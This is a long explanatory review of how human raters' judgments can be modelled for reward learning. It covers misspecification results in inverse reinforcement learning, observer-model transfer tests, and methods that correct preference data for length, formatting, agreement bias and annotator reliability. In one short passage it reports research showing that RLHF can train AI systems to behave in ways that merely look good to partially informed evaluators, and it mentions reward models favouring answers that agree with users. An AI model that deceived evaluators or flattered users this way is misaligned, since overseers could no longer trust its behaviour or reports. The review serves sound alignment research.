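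Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can have the wrong β and still rank every course of action correctly. No other mistake is guaranteed to preserve the full ranking. If the learner only needs to find the best course of action, it is enough that the person takes each action at least some of the time and the best one most often. This weaker condition fails when most raters prefer a long, mistaken answer. A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee under any misspecification.

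Their most surprising result is that even a tiny error in the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with an immediate one, can lead to a very wrong reward. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.95, and a reward gives 95 points for entering a room and takes away 100 for leaving it a step later. The later penalty counts as exactly 95 points on entry, so the two cancel. The learner could add this pair to the inferred reward, at any size, without changing any predicted action. If the true factor is 0.96, each visit has a net value of -1 point. With amounts a thousand times larger, the net value is -1,000 points, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. A smaller error in the discount factor wouldn't prevent this, because the amounts can always be larger. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how the environment responds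 to actions.

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors of both kinds did little harm. The main difference is that they required a single best-fitting reward, which excludes these canceling payments. Their experiments also had only one unknown number. They measured the distance between reward parameters, which Skalse and Abate criticize. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by that measure but lead to opposite actions. Doubling a reward moves it a long way but doesn't change which actions are best.

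Skalse and Abate's results are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that a typical learner will fail. Skalse and Abate also prove that a slight change in observed behavior can reverse the inferred reward, but they acknowledge that the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything. Developers may find that a good model of the person isn't enough if the reward can take any form. Restricting its form would help, but this adds another assumption about what people value.

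Two papers from 2026 support the more benign results. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when a person is slightly mistaken about a task's objective, the inferred reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behavior does. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* studies learning from preferences when parts of the environment are hidden. It bounds the bias from inaccurate beliefs about those parts. The bound shrinks with the square root of the inaccuracy, so halving the bound requires cutting the inaccuracy to a quarter, as in the theorem of Hong and colleagues.

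Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask how much of a person's beliefs a learner has to model. They start from a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their positive feedback rewarded the wrong behavior. A learner with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs could interpret that feedback as approval of grasping.

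In their model, feedback is the sum of the values the evaluator places on each feature of the behavior, weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. Suppose an evaluator always believes that grasping and lifting occur together and gives 1 point when they seem to. The learner can infer only that the two values add up to 1, not what a grasp without a lift would be worth. This ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

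Lang and Forré also prove that the learner doesn't need to know the evaluator's exact beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical, and nobody knows yet how well this would work with real evaluators.

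### The same risk in direct fitting

Direct fitting doesn't avoid these problems, because the logistic formula is also a model of the person. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that formula when it bounds the error from training a reward model on a limited number of comparisons, so the bound doesn't cover a bias that the raters share. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did, RLHF favors the behavior that looks best from what they see, even with unlimited comparisons. The proof assumes that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs, which the paper calls false in practice but optimistic.

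Comparisons do make the mistake about the peanuts less likely, because the developer knows which two answers the rater had to choose from. A rater may still overlook part of an answer, though.

The example of the two medical answers shows how the risks compare. As before, direct fitting gives A a lead of 0.41. Suppose that misplaced trust in length added 0.6 to A's lead. Without it, B would be ahead by 0.19. An observer model subtracts whatever it assumes the bias to be:

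| Assumed effect of the bias | Inferred lead of A | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct fitting) | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 (correct) | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.49 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | −1.09 | 0.9 |

Here the correction reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the true bias. Even a quite inaccurate model can therefore help, but reducing the error doesn't always change the decision: with an assumed bias of 0.3, the learner still prefers the wrong answer. If the raters had really wanted the extra detail, direct fitting would have been right and every correction in the table would have introduced an error.

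A developer who doesn't know the size of the bias could try several values and see which rankings change. In this example, B ranks above A once the assumed bias exceeds 0.41, so this pair would be worth showing to a pharmacist.

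## Whether fitted observer models predict judgments in new conditions

Before relying on a model of how people judge, a developer can fit it in some conditions and check its predictions in others. The difficulty of this test depends on what changes between the conditions. The table lists five kinds of change for people who rate medical answers.

| What changes | Example | Should a regression on past ratings still work? |
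|---|---|---|
| Items of the same kind | More answers from the same assistant | Yes, if the cues keep their ranges and correlations |
| The reliability of a cue | Raters have less time to check the content | Only if the training data included hurried ratings |
| A cue disappears | Raters can no longer open the sources that an answer cites | Only if the sources were sometimes missing before |
| The task | Raters estimate the chance that an answer is right instead of choosing the better of two | No, because it was fitted to a different question |
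| The people | Nurses replace members of the public | Only if both groups use the cues alike |

An observer model has separate parts for noise, prior and loss, so a researcher can change one and keep the others fixed. The model can then predict judgments in cases where the regression cannot. The accuracy of these predictions depends on whether the other parts also stay the same in people.

### New items of the same kind

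Knowing which items people consider alike helps when there are few labels. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions on ten scales, including honesty and fairness. A learning program spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions and receiving noisy ratings as feedback. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

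The program assumed that similar actions have similar ratings. In a simple case with two tried actions, it predicts the rating of a new one as

prediction = g · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known ratings relative to the average, g is the similarity of the new action to each of them, and p is their similarity to each other. If the ratings are −20 and −30, g is 0.6 and p is 0.5, the prediction is −20. Underestimating g by 0.3 changes it to −10, while underestimating p by 0.3 changes it only to −25. What matters most is knowing how the new items relate to the old ones.

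The similarities came from about 20 language models. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the better the program did on the unseen actions. The exception was ratings of difficulty, where the match made no significant difference. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. Their program is still a case of direct fitting, because it learns average ratings without modeling how people reached them.

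Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, trained a neural network first on artificial choices generated by BEAST, a psychological model of how people choose between gambles, and then on real choices. The resulting network beat all earlier methods on two benchmark datasets with at most a few hundred problems each, where ordinary networks trained only on people's choices did poorly. The researchers also collected more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems. Training on BEAST's choices first helped most when the network could learn from only a small part of this larger dataset.

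With that much data, requiring a model to follow a theory can limit how well it predicts. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared neural networks on almost 10,000 choices between two gambles. Some networks had to follow the form of a classic theory, such as expected utility, and could learn only the shape of the curves within it. The least constrained network, which could value each gamble differently depending on the other, predicted best when given enough data. The researchers then used it as a guide to build a simpler model, which switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities.

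The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim and colleagues describe each visitor by the weights they give to a few abstract features of the people at risk. They assume that visitors from the same group tend to have similar weights, so they can estimate a person's weights from a few answers. In *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths trained a neural network on a large sample of the site's roughly 40 million decisions and looked for dilemmas where it disagreed with a simple model of moral choice. Because the network had averaged out much of the noise, they could use these disagreements to identify which principles to add to the simple model.

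For new items of the same kind, a structured model is most useful when there are dozens or hundreds of problems, and a flexible network can predict better when there are many thousands. A hybrid can do well in both cases. The structured model does not have to describe the mind correctly to be useful, since even a rough theory can supply obvious patterns that a network would otherwise have to learn from the data.

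### The transfer test

Accurate or even optimal judgments don't prove that a person combines a prior, a likelihood and a loss function. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, show that a person could make nearly optimal judgments by memorizing which response works in each situation.

Suppose someone must find targets hidden in one of two regions, using a cue that is either sharp or blurred. With feedback, they could learn a separate rule for each of the four combinations. If the experimenter then introduces a third level of blur, they will have no rule for it and will need more feedback. Someone who instead knows how widely the targets scatter in each region can respond sensibly at once, because they only have to judge how blurred the new cue is. The transfer test changes one part of the problem and examines people's responses before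 they can learn from feedback.

Fitted observer models often predict people's behavior when the penalties for errors change. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) describes experiments in which people had 700 milliseconds to touch a green circle on a screen. They first practiced without penalties, which gave them a chance to learn how much their movements scattered. Touching the green circle then earned 2.5 cents, but touching a red circle that overlapped it could cost 12.5 cents. People shifted their aim away from the red circle by about the amount that would earn them the most, given their scatter. They did so from the first few trials, with no sign of gradual learning.

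In a later experiment, rewards depended on when people touched the target. The researchers simulated a learner that adjusts its timing after each penalty or miss. Its average timing ended up roughly right, but its successive attempts were correlated and more variable than in training. People's attempts showed neither pattern.

The same review also reports failures. When two penalty regions had different values, people made systematic errors in where they aimed. When they had to touch two targets within one time limit, they spent slightly more time on the first even if the second was worth five times as much. People can evidently combine a new loss function with what they already know about their own noise, but only when the function is fairly simple.

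### A change in how reliable a cue is

The fluency example in an earlier section relied on this kind of transfer, because it assumed that hurried raters give less weight to their impression of the substance. Evidence is mixed on whether people adjust these weights by the right amount.

In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020), people looked for a hidden octopus on a screen. White and black octopuses had different home regions, one narrow and one wide. The cue was eight dots scattered around the octopus's true position. The dots had either a small or a medium spread for the first 900 trials, and the last 600 trials added a large spread. The ideal weight for the center of the dots again depends on precision, and the average of eight dots is eight times as precise as a single dot. For the wide region, which had a standard deviation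 of 2.5% of the screen's width, the ideal weights are 0.99, 0.85 and 0.58 for the small, medium and large spreads of 0.6%, 3% and 6%.

The first experiment had 26 participants. Their weight for the large spread was lower than for the medium spread, but not significantly, and both were well above the ideal. Participants had learned the home regions accurately but used this prior too little. On trials without dots, their guesses typically had a spread of 1.4% for the narrow region and 2.5% for the wide one, compared with true values of 1.3% and 2.5%. Memorized responses don't explain the result, since the weight for the large spread should then have fallen with more feedback, and it didn't.

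In a second experiment, 12 new people got a hint that one kind of octopus stays in a particular area while the other moves around more. They gave the large spread significantly less weight than the medium one, as the transfer test requires, but their weights were still far from ideal. Kiryakova and colleagues could explain much of the gap with a model in which people allow for their own imprecision in using the dots but not for how widely the dots are scattered.

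In 2014, Sato and Kording found clearer transfer with a simpler task. Their participants learned one prior with two levels of cue noise. The prior then changed, and people practiced the new one with only one of those levels. When the other level returned, without feedback, people immediately gave the cue a different weight than they had under the old prior. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) also paired a familiar prior with a likelihood that people had not seen alongside it, and reported in *Are we really Bayesian?* that transfer was suboptimal.

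Even when people adjust in the right direction, they may misjudge how noisy a cue is. Maloney and Zhang describe an experiment in which people moved a cursor to a target while seeing the cursor's position only as a cloud of dots. The clouds had standard deviations of 1 and 2 centimeters, but people's corrections implied that they took the uncertainty to be 0.67 and 0.8 centimeters.

For the hurried rater, the regression predicted that 3 extra units of fluency would still add 0.5 to a rating, and the observer model predicted 1.0. These experiments suggest the true figure could easily lie between the two. A developer could collect ratings under one shorter time limit, estimate how strongly raters respond to the loss of reliability, and then test the model on a third time limit. This would be a fairer test than assuming an ideal adjustment, and would require much less data than collecting ratings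 under every time limit that might matter.

### A lost cue

People with no working sense of balance in the inner ear let researchers test what happens when a cue disappears completely. The model that Clemens and colleagues fitted to healthy people predicts that, without the otoliths, the prior for being upright will have more influence, so these patients will make larger errors when judging the visual vertical at large tilts. It also predicts that their judgments will be more variable than healthy people's, but equally variable at every tilt.

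The average values from the original fits give a rough size for the first effect. At a tilt of 90 degrees, the model predicts that a healthy person will estimate a head tilt of 56 degrees. Removing the otoliths leaves the body and neck signals with a weight of 0.53 and the prior with 0.47, so the estimate falls to 47 degrees. With the eye term unchanged, the error in the line's direction grows from 19 to 28 degrees. It grows to 43 degrees if the eye term is dropped too. Dropping the term would make sense if it represents eye roll, because these patients' eyes don't roll when they tilt their heads.

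*Sensory substitution in bilateral vestibular a-reflexic patients* tested six patients who had lost all function in both inner ears because of a hereditary disease, and six healthy people of similar age. Everyone judged the visual vertical and their own body tilt, both upright and lying at 90 degrees.

| | Prediction for patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the visual vertical at 90° | Larger than in healthy people | Slightly larger; just short of significance at 90° |
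| Error in body tilt at 90° | No large error | 5.7° in patients, 5.3° in healthy people |
| Variability compared with healthy people | Higher in both tasks | No significant difference in either task |
| Variability at 90° compared with upright | The same | Higher in both tasks |

The prediction about errors in the visual vertical roughly held, though the difference seems to have been smaller than the calculation above suggests. The predictions about variability failed. A regression that treated the patients like everyone else would have done about as well. But with only six patients, the study could easily have missed real differences. The patients had also lost their vestibular function over many years, so they had time to learn to use other signals better. A sudden loss might have different effects.

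To explain the variability, the researchers changed the model so that the body's signals become noisier with tilt, as the otoliths' signals do. They added this assumption after seeing the results, so it can't count as a successful prediction. But *Psychophysical Evaluation of Sensory Reweighting in Bilateral Vestibulopathy* (Medendorp, Alberts and colleagues, 2018) reports that later experiments, which tilted the head and body by different amounts, also found that the body's signals become noisier with tilt. The failed prediction had therefore pointed to a specific error in the model. A failed regression is usually less informative because it doesn't separate the contributions of different senses.

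The same review describes a study of 16 patients who judged whether a rod was vertical inside a tilted frame. They gave the frame two to three times as much weight as healthy people do, except for two patients who relied little on it and gave a high weight to their remaining bodily senses. The model would lead one to expect an increase, but the researchers estimated the weights by fitting the model to the patients' own judgments. A stricter test would have kept the values from healthy people, removed the otoliths from the model and predicted the size of the increase. Medendorp and colleagues suggest that patients who rely heavily on vision may benefit more from visual balance training, and the others from training that focuses on bodily sensations. This would test the weights, but nobody had tried it when they proposed it.

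So far, a model fitted to healthy people has predicted roughly how losing a cue changes the average judgment, but not how it changes the variability of judgments. A developer who hides the length of AI answers or removes their citations should expect similar prediction errors, and collect some new ratings before trusting a model fitted to the old ones.

### The same person in a new task

A stronger reason to model the person is that the same expectations may lie behind several kinds of judgment. *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2013) tested this with faces. Ten people chose the more familiar of two faces in one task and picked the odd one out of three in the other.

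The faces varied along two dimensions of shape. The researchers assumed that each person has a prior over this space, which represents how common the person expects each kind of face to be. In the familiarity task, the model chooses the face with the higher prior probability. In the odd-one-out task, the model assumes that two of the pictures are slightly distorted versions of one face and that the third shows another. If two pictures show common kinds of faces, they could easily be two different people, so the model is more likely to treat one of them as the odd one out. In 90% of the trials, all three faces were equally far apart, so only the prior could determine the model's answer.

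The researchers estimated each person's prior twice, once from each task. The priors differed a lot between people, but much less between the two tasks for the same person. A person's two priors were most alike among people who answered repeated questions consistently, which suggests that noise caused some of the remaining difference.

The priors also predicted behavior across tasks. A person's prior from the familiarity task predicted their odd-one-out choices as accurately as their prior from the odd-one-out task itself. Simply predicting that people would pick the most or least familiar face as the odd one out did much worse, sometimes no better than chance. The person's expectations about faces carried over between tasks, but the model needed a separate rule for using them in each one.

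Houlsby and colleagues compared their observer model with a Gaussian process classifier, a flexible method fitted directly to each person's choices. The observer model predicted new choices significantly better in the familiarity task, but its advantage in the odd-one-out task was only marginally significant (p = 0.076). The classifier could not predict across tasks, because it learns only which face people pick in answer to one question.

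This is the best evidence that fitting an observer model can reveal something a regression can't. But it comes from ten people and a very simple set of faces, and the researchers knew what each task asked people to do. They suggest the method could also use questionnaire answers to estimate people's expectations about more abstract matters, such as moral beliefs. That would require an equally good account of how people turn beliefs into answers.

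### When cue weights differ between tasks

Houlsby's result concerns priors, but cue weights can change greatly from one task to another. In *Multisensory Interactions in Head and Body Centered Perception of Verticality*, De Winkel, Edel and colleagues (2021) had ten people stand on a tilting platform while a headset showed them the surrounding room at various angles. People aligned a rod with gravity in one task and adjusted the platform until they felt upright in the other. Turning the room by 36 degrees shifted the rod by about 9 degrees but the platform by only about a quarter of a degree. A weight for vision estimated from the rod task would be about 40 times too large for the platform task.

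This looks like strong evidence against a stable set of weights, and it is. It is not necessarily evidence against a stable observer. The researchers proposed that the rod task depends on the perceived tilt of the head, and the platform task on the perceived tilt of the body. As in the model of Clemens and colleagues, each estimate combines a direct signal with an indirect one that has to be corrected for the angle of the neck. Here the head's signals include vision as well as the inner ear. The indirect signal's weight is then

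for the head: σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_b² + σ_n²)

for the body: σ_b² / (σ_h² + σ_b² + σ_n²)

where σ_h, σ_b and σ_n are the noise of the head, body and neck signals. Their typical fitted values were 8.6, 0.8 and 9.3 degrees when everything was upright. The formulas then give the body's signals a weight of 0.46 in judging the head, but give the head's signals a weight of only 0.004 in judging the body. The same three noise levels therefore produce very different weights in the two tasks.

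This version of the model fitted better than one that let the weights vary freely, by 111 points of BIC, and better than a regression with separate effects for every condition, by 203 points. It was the best of the three versions of the observer model for eight of the ten people. However, the variance it explained in each person's responses ranged from 2% to 94%.

De Winkel and colleagues fitted both tasks together, so they explained the difference between them but didn't predict it. Predicting it would have been hard because, in the formula for the rod task, the noise of the body and neck affects the judgment only through the sum σ_b² + σ_n², so rod settings don't determine how much of that sum comes from the body. If all of it came from the neck, vision would have no influence on the platform task, and if all of it came from the body, the head's signals would get a weight of 0.54. The rod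 data alone are compatible with anything in between.

Even a good model that fits the old task well can therefore predict a new task only if the old task determined every part of the model that the new one uses. A developer who has only comparisons between AI answers may face the same difficulty in predicting how likely raters will think each answer is to be correct. Length might strongly affect which answer people prefer but barely affect which one they believe, or the reverse. Some measurements from both tasks would help, such as a small set of answers that the same people both compare and check for accuracy.

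### A network trained on many tasks

A large enough network might learn to predict choices in new tasks by training on many others. Binz and colleagues tried this with Centaur, which they presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialized cognitive models did. It also predicted choices better than the original Llama when the researchers changed the story around a task from the training data, added a third option to a task that had offered two, or moved to logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

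Critics have questioned whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always choose the same letter. A person who understood this would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It did predict those choices better when given the original instructions. Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated as many as 256.

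These tests show that success on a few new tasks doesn't guarantee success on others, especially where the right answer depends on reading the instructions or on a human limit that rarely showed up in the training data. An explicit memory limit in a cognitive model would have prevented the 256-digit answer. Centaur's successes still count, because a model can predict well in ordinary experiments without understanding unusual instructions. A person's earlier choices in an experiment are strong evidence about the next one. For a value learner, Centaur is closer to direct fitting than to an observer model, since it has no separate part that represents what a person wants.

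### New people

Both methods are hard to apply to a new population. The faces that one person found familiar did little to predict another person's expectations. Two of the 16 vestibular patients compensated differently from the rest, although all 16 had the same disease. Wynn and colleagues note that their ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States and don't represent everyone's values.

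An observer model has no automatic advantage when the raters change. Its form may carry over, but its noise levels, priors and costs describe the people it was fitted to. Kim and colleagues' approach to the Moral Machine starts from what is typical of the group and revises it with each answer the new person gives. If nurses replace members of the public as raters, the developer could start with the old model and use a few hundred of the nurses' ratings to find out which parts need to change. A regression can start from group averages in the same way, but the observer model also gives a reason to expect certain changes. For example, nurses should have a less noisy impression of medical substance and so rely less on fluency.

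### From a new judgment to a value

Successful predictions in new conditions can be evidence against some explanations of a rating. For example, varying the time limit can provide evidence against the idea that raters only enjoy fluent writing. But no number of successful predictions can rule out every wrong explanation, because Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation would pass any transfer test that the sensible one passes.

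Houlsby and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people to pick the odd one out. They could then assume that people were trying to do so, and attribute the pattern of choices to expectations about faces. A developer who asks people for the "better" answer doesn't know what they are looking for. The developer could fit a model that correctly predicts how the same people will rate longer answers, hurried answers and answers without citations, and still not know whether they would want their liking for length to count.

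## Correcting human feedback on AI answers for the cues raters use

A developer who asks people which answer is "better" can at least find out which cues their choices follow. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward dense answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant. One evaluator complained that an answer named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the prompt had asked for only one. Another prompt asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini's answer pointed this out but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the inconsistency.

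The evaluators also mixed up the criteria they were scoring, for example by treating correctness as a matter of depth. This is a problem for Coyne's proposal to split annotation into separate dimensions, because people may still let their judgment of one dimension affect another. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and the analysis was mostly qualitative, so the study shows how such cues can mislead people but not how often they do.

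Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for cues without deciding in advance what to look for. They represented each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and, for each pair of answers, subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists down into a few recognizable features, then learned 32 recurring differences in each dataset, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much that feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

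| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF, comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |

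Formatting is associated with winning even after the regression accounts for length. A confident tone seems to help on Reddit and hurt in PRISM, where many conversations are about controversial topics, so a correction fitted to one dataset could adjust scores in the wrong direction on another. Oliveira and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that phrases such as "I am sure" make people trust an answer more.

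These features are only correlated with people's choices. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results can't show whether good formatting makes people overlook mistakes. And we can estimate how much weight people give a cue only if the answers they compare differ on it. PRISM's answers came from many language models and differ a lot in style and willingness to answer. In another dataset, a single model wrote all the answers to each prompt and was told to express diverse values, so the answers differ more in content.

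Agreement with the user is another cue. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that reward models can favor answers that agree with a user's stated view, whether or not the view is correct.

### Holding length and style constant

The simplest correction adds the suspect cue to the regression. In the version that Movva and colleagues use, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

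a + b · (difference in a feature) + c · (difference in length)

The developer fits all three coefficients and then ignores the last term when scoring answers. Formatting or any other measurable style can have its own term.

In the medicine example, A is 160 words longer than B and leads by 0.41 in log-odds. If a regression on many pairs finds that each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, then A's extra length adds 0.48. At equal length, A would trail by 0.07 and win about 48% of the time.

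The length coefficient also includes the effect of anything that tends to come with length and has no term of its own. Some of that is padding, but some may be useful information, and a developer who ignores the length term stops giving credit for both. Ng and colleagues list other ways to correct for length, including balancing the lengths in the training data, penalizing long answers and building reward models that score length separately from quality. With these methods, too, the developer has to decide how much of the preference for length is a mistake.

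Movva and colleagues went further and changed some labels. LMArena users often voted against refusals, even when the alternative was toxic. Relabeling the harmful examples improved a reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its general performance. The researchers had decided that an AI system shouldn't learn from those votes, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

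### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Raters often disagree about the same answer. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, one of the three evaluators gave a travel plan the lowest possible score for relevance, another gave it a middling score, and the third gave it the highest. A developer could take the majority view or try to work out whose judgment to trust.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, take the second approach. They assume that every pair has a true preference that nobody observes, which can be A, B or a tie. Each annotator j has a probability Cⱼ(t, v) of voting v when the true preference is t. Given the votes on a pair,

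P(true preference is t) ∝ π(t) · C₁(t, v₁) · C₂(t, v₂) · …

where π(t) is how common each true preference is overall. The method alternates between two steps. It estimates the true preferences from the votes and the annotators' probabilities, then re-estimates those probabilities from the inferred preferences, until the estimates settle.

Suppose three annotators who are right 60% of the time vote for A, and two who are right 90% of the time vote for B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, ties are impossible, and the annotators' errors are independent, the odds in favor of B are (0.9/0.1)² · (0.4/0.6)³, or 24 to 1, even though a majority vote would pick A.

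Huang and colleagues also give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. When annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51. They tested the method on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Because HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, they treated each position in its list of annotations as one person.

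The method improved most benchmark scores. One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, reports how often a model's answers beat those of a version of GPT-4, with and without a correction for length. The largest gain on MultiPref was from 69% to 85% without the correction, but only from 73% to 80% with it, so correcting for length removes more than half of the apparent gain. Neither figure measures whether the method correctly inferred the annotators' true preferences.

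The method measures reliability by agreement, so it can't detect a bias that all the annotators share. It can even penalize the one person who doesn't share it. Imagine that four raters always choose the longer answer, while a pharmacist always chooses the accurate one. If the longer answer is accurate in 80% of pairs, the results would be:

| | Actual accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
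|---|---|---|
| Each of the four raters | 80% | 100% |
| Pharmacist | 100% | 80% |

The most likely explanation under the model is that the four raters are always right, because independent errors would rarely produce perfect agreement. The raters' probabilities can represent a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first, but not of choosing the longer one. Giving more weight to unanimous votes therefore makes a shared bias more influential.

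The model also requires every pair to have a true preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues' repeated ratings make doubtful. Huang and colleagues say they use the true preference as a statistical summary and don't mean that every pair has one objectively correct answer.

### Separating genuine factors from spurious ones

Ng and colleagues try to remove spurious cues from the reward model's input. They assume that hidden factors, such as accuracy or tone, generate each text. They first prove that when the developer can measure the suspect cue, a learner can recover all the information in the factors that are independent of it, without mixing in the other factors. A reward model that uses only those independent factors won't respond to the cue.

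The proof assumes that the text fully determines the hidden factors, and that changing the cue changes the probability of anything that depends on the cue-related factors. It also assumes that the learner matches the data distribution exactly. Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem treats every factor that isn't independent of the cue as spurious. If accurate answers tend to be longer in the training data, accuracy isn't independent of length, so the method may discard it.

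The second theorem doesn't require a measured cue. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and that the weights vary enough between annotators. The learner keeps only the factors that every annotator uses. For example, if one person rewards accuracy, relevance and length, and another rewards accuracy, relevance and formatting, the learner keeps accuracy and relevance.

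These shared factors are the genuine ones only if every rater uses all of the genuine factors and no spurious factor is common to everyone. If all raters reward length, the method will keep it, because nothing in their ratings distinguishes length from a genuine factor. The method will also drop medical accuracy if even one rater can't judge it and so doesn't use it.

The researchers trained a network to compress each text into two groups of factors and reconstruct the text from them, with a penalty if the first group depended on the cue. They then trained a reward model on the first group alone. They tested this method on answers to questions and on shoe reviews. They added "Yes, you are right." to some of the answers, so that agreement usually went with the better answer during training but less often in some of the tests. They selected the shoe reviews so that positive ones mentioned color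 and negative ones mentioned size, then weakened or reversed this pattern.

| Lowest accuracy across the test conditions | Agreement | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Reward model with an earlier correction | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Reward model using only the first group of factors | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The correction clearly helped, although 0.63 isn't far above guessing. The researchers created both spurious patterns themselves and specified which cue the method should remove. They didn't test the version that relies on differences between annotators, which a developer would need to correct an unknown bias.

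### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Horter and colleagues leave the text alone and vary the rationality parameter β from one comparison to the next. A language model, acting as a bias detector, estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For one of their datasets, they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. With these settings, β is 0.998 when D is 0.2 but only 0.002 when D is 0.6, so the method keeps most choices almost in full or nearly ignores them.

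D depends on both the question and the rater's choice, so a rater who resists a tempting wrong answer keeps a high β, and their choice is especially useful. When Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29 biases, after the researchers excluded stereotyping. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated the labels rather than collecting them from people, with three labels preferring the biased answer for every one preferring the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to fine-tune a language model.

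| | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bias detector | ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| How often the detector identified the more biased answer | 98% | 82% |
| Correct answers before fine-tuning | 41% | 42% |
| Correct answers after training with β fixed at 1 | about 10% | about 2% |
| Correct answers after training with variable β | 49% | 68% |

With β fixed, the language model learned to give the biased answer almost every time. Varying β prevented this on both datasets. On CogBias, the model also did much better than before fine-tuning. The gain on BRU was not statistically significant, since only 21 questions were left for testing. Horter and colleagues then varied the ratio of biased to correct labels on CogBias. At 1:1, the model gave correct answers 83% of the time with varying β and 48% with fixed β. At 5:1, the figures were 54% and 2%. Training on CogBias did not significantly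 change the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

The method gives suspect labels less weight but never inverts them. (Horter and colleagues did reverse the detector's scores for types of bias where it tended to be wrong, using 20 labeled examples of each type.) The correct answer can still get the higher reward when correct labels are in the minority, if their β is high enough. If biased labels outnumber correct ones 3:1, β must be more than three times as high for correct labels as for biased ones. With the two medical answers, where 60% of raters chose A, B gets the higher reward if β for choices of A is less than two thirds of β for choices of B.

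If every rater had chosen A, however, no positive β could put B ahead. An observer model still could in principle, if it had separate evidence of how much the raters trusted length.

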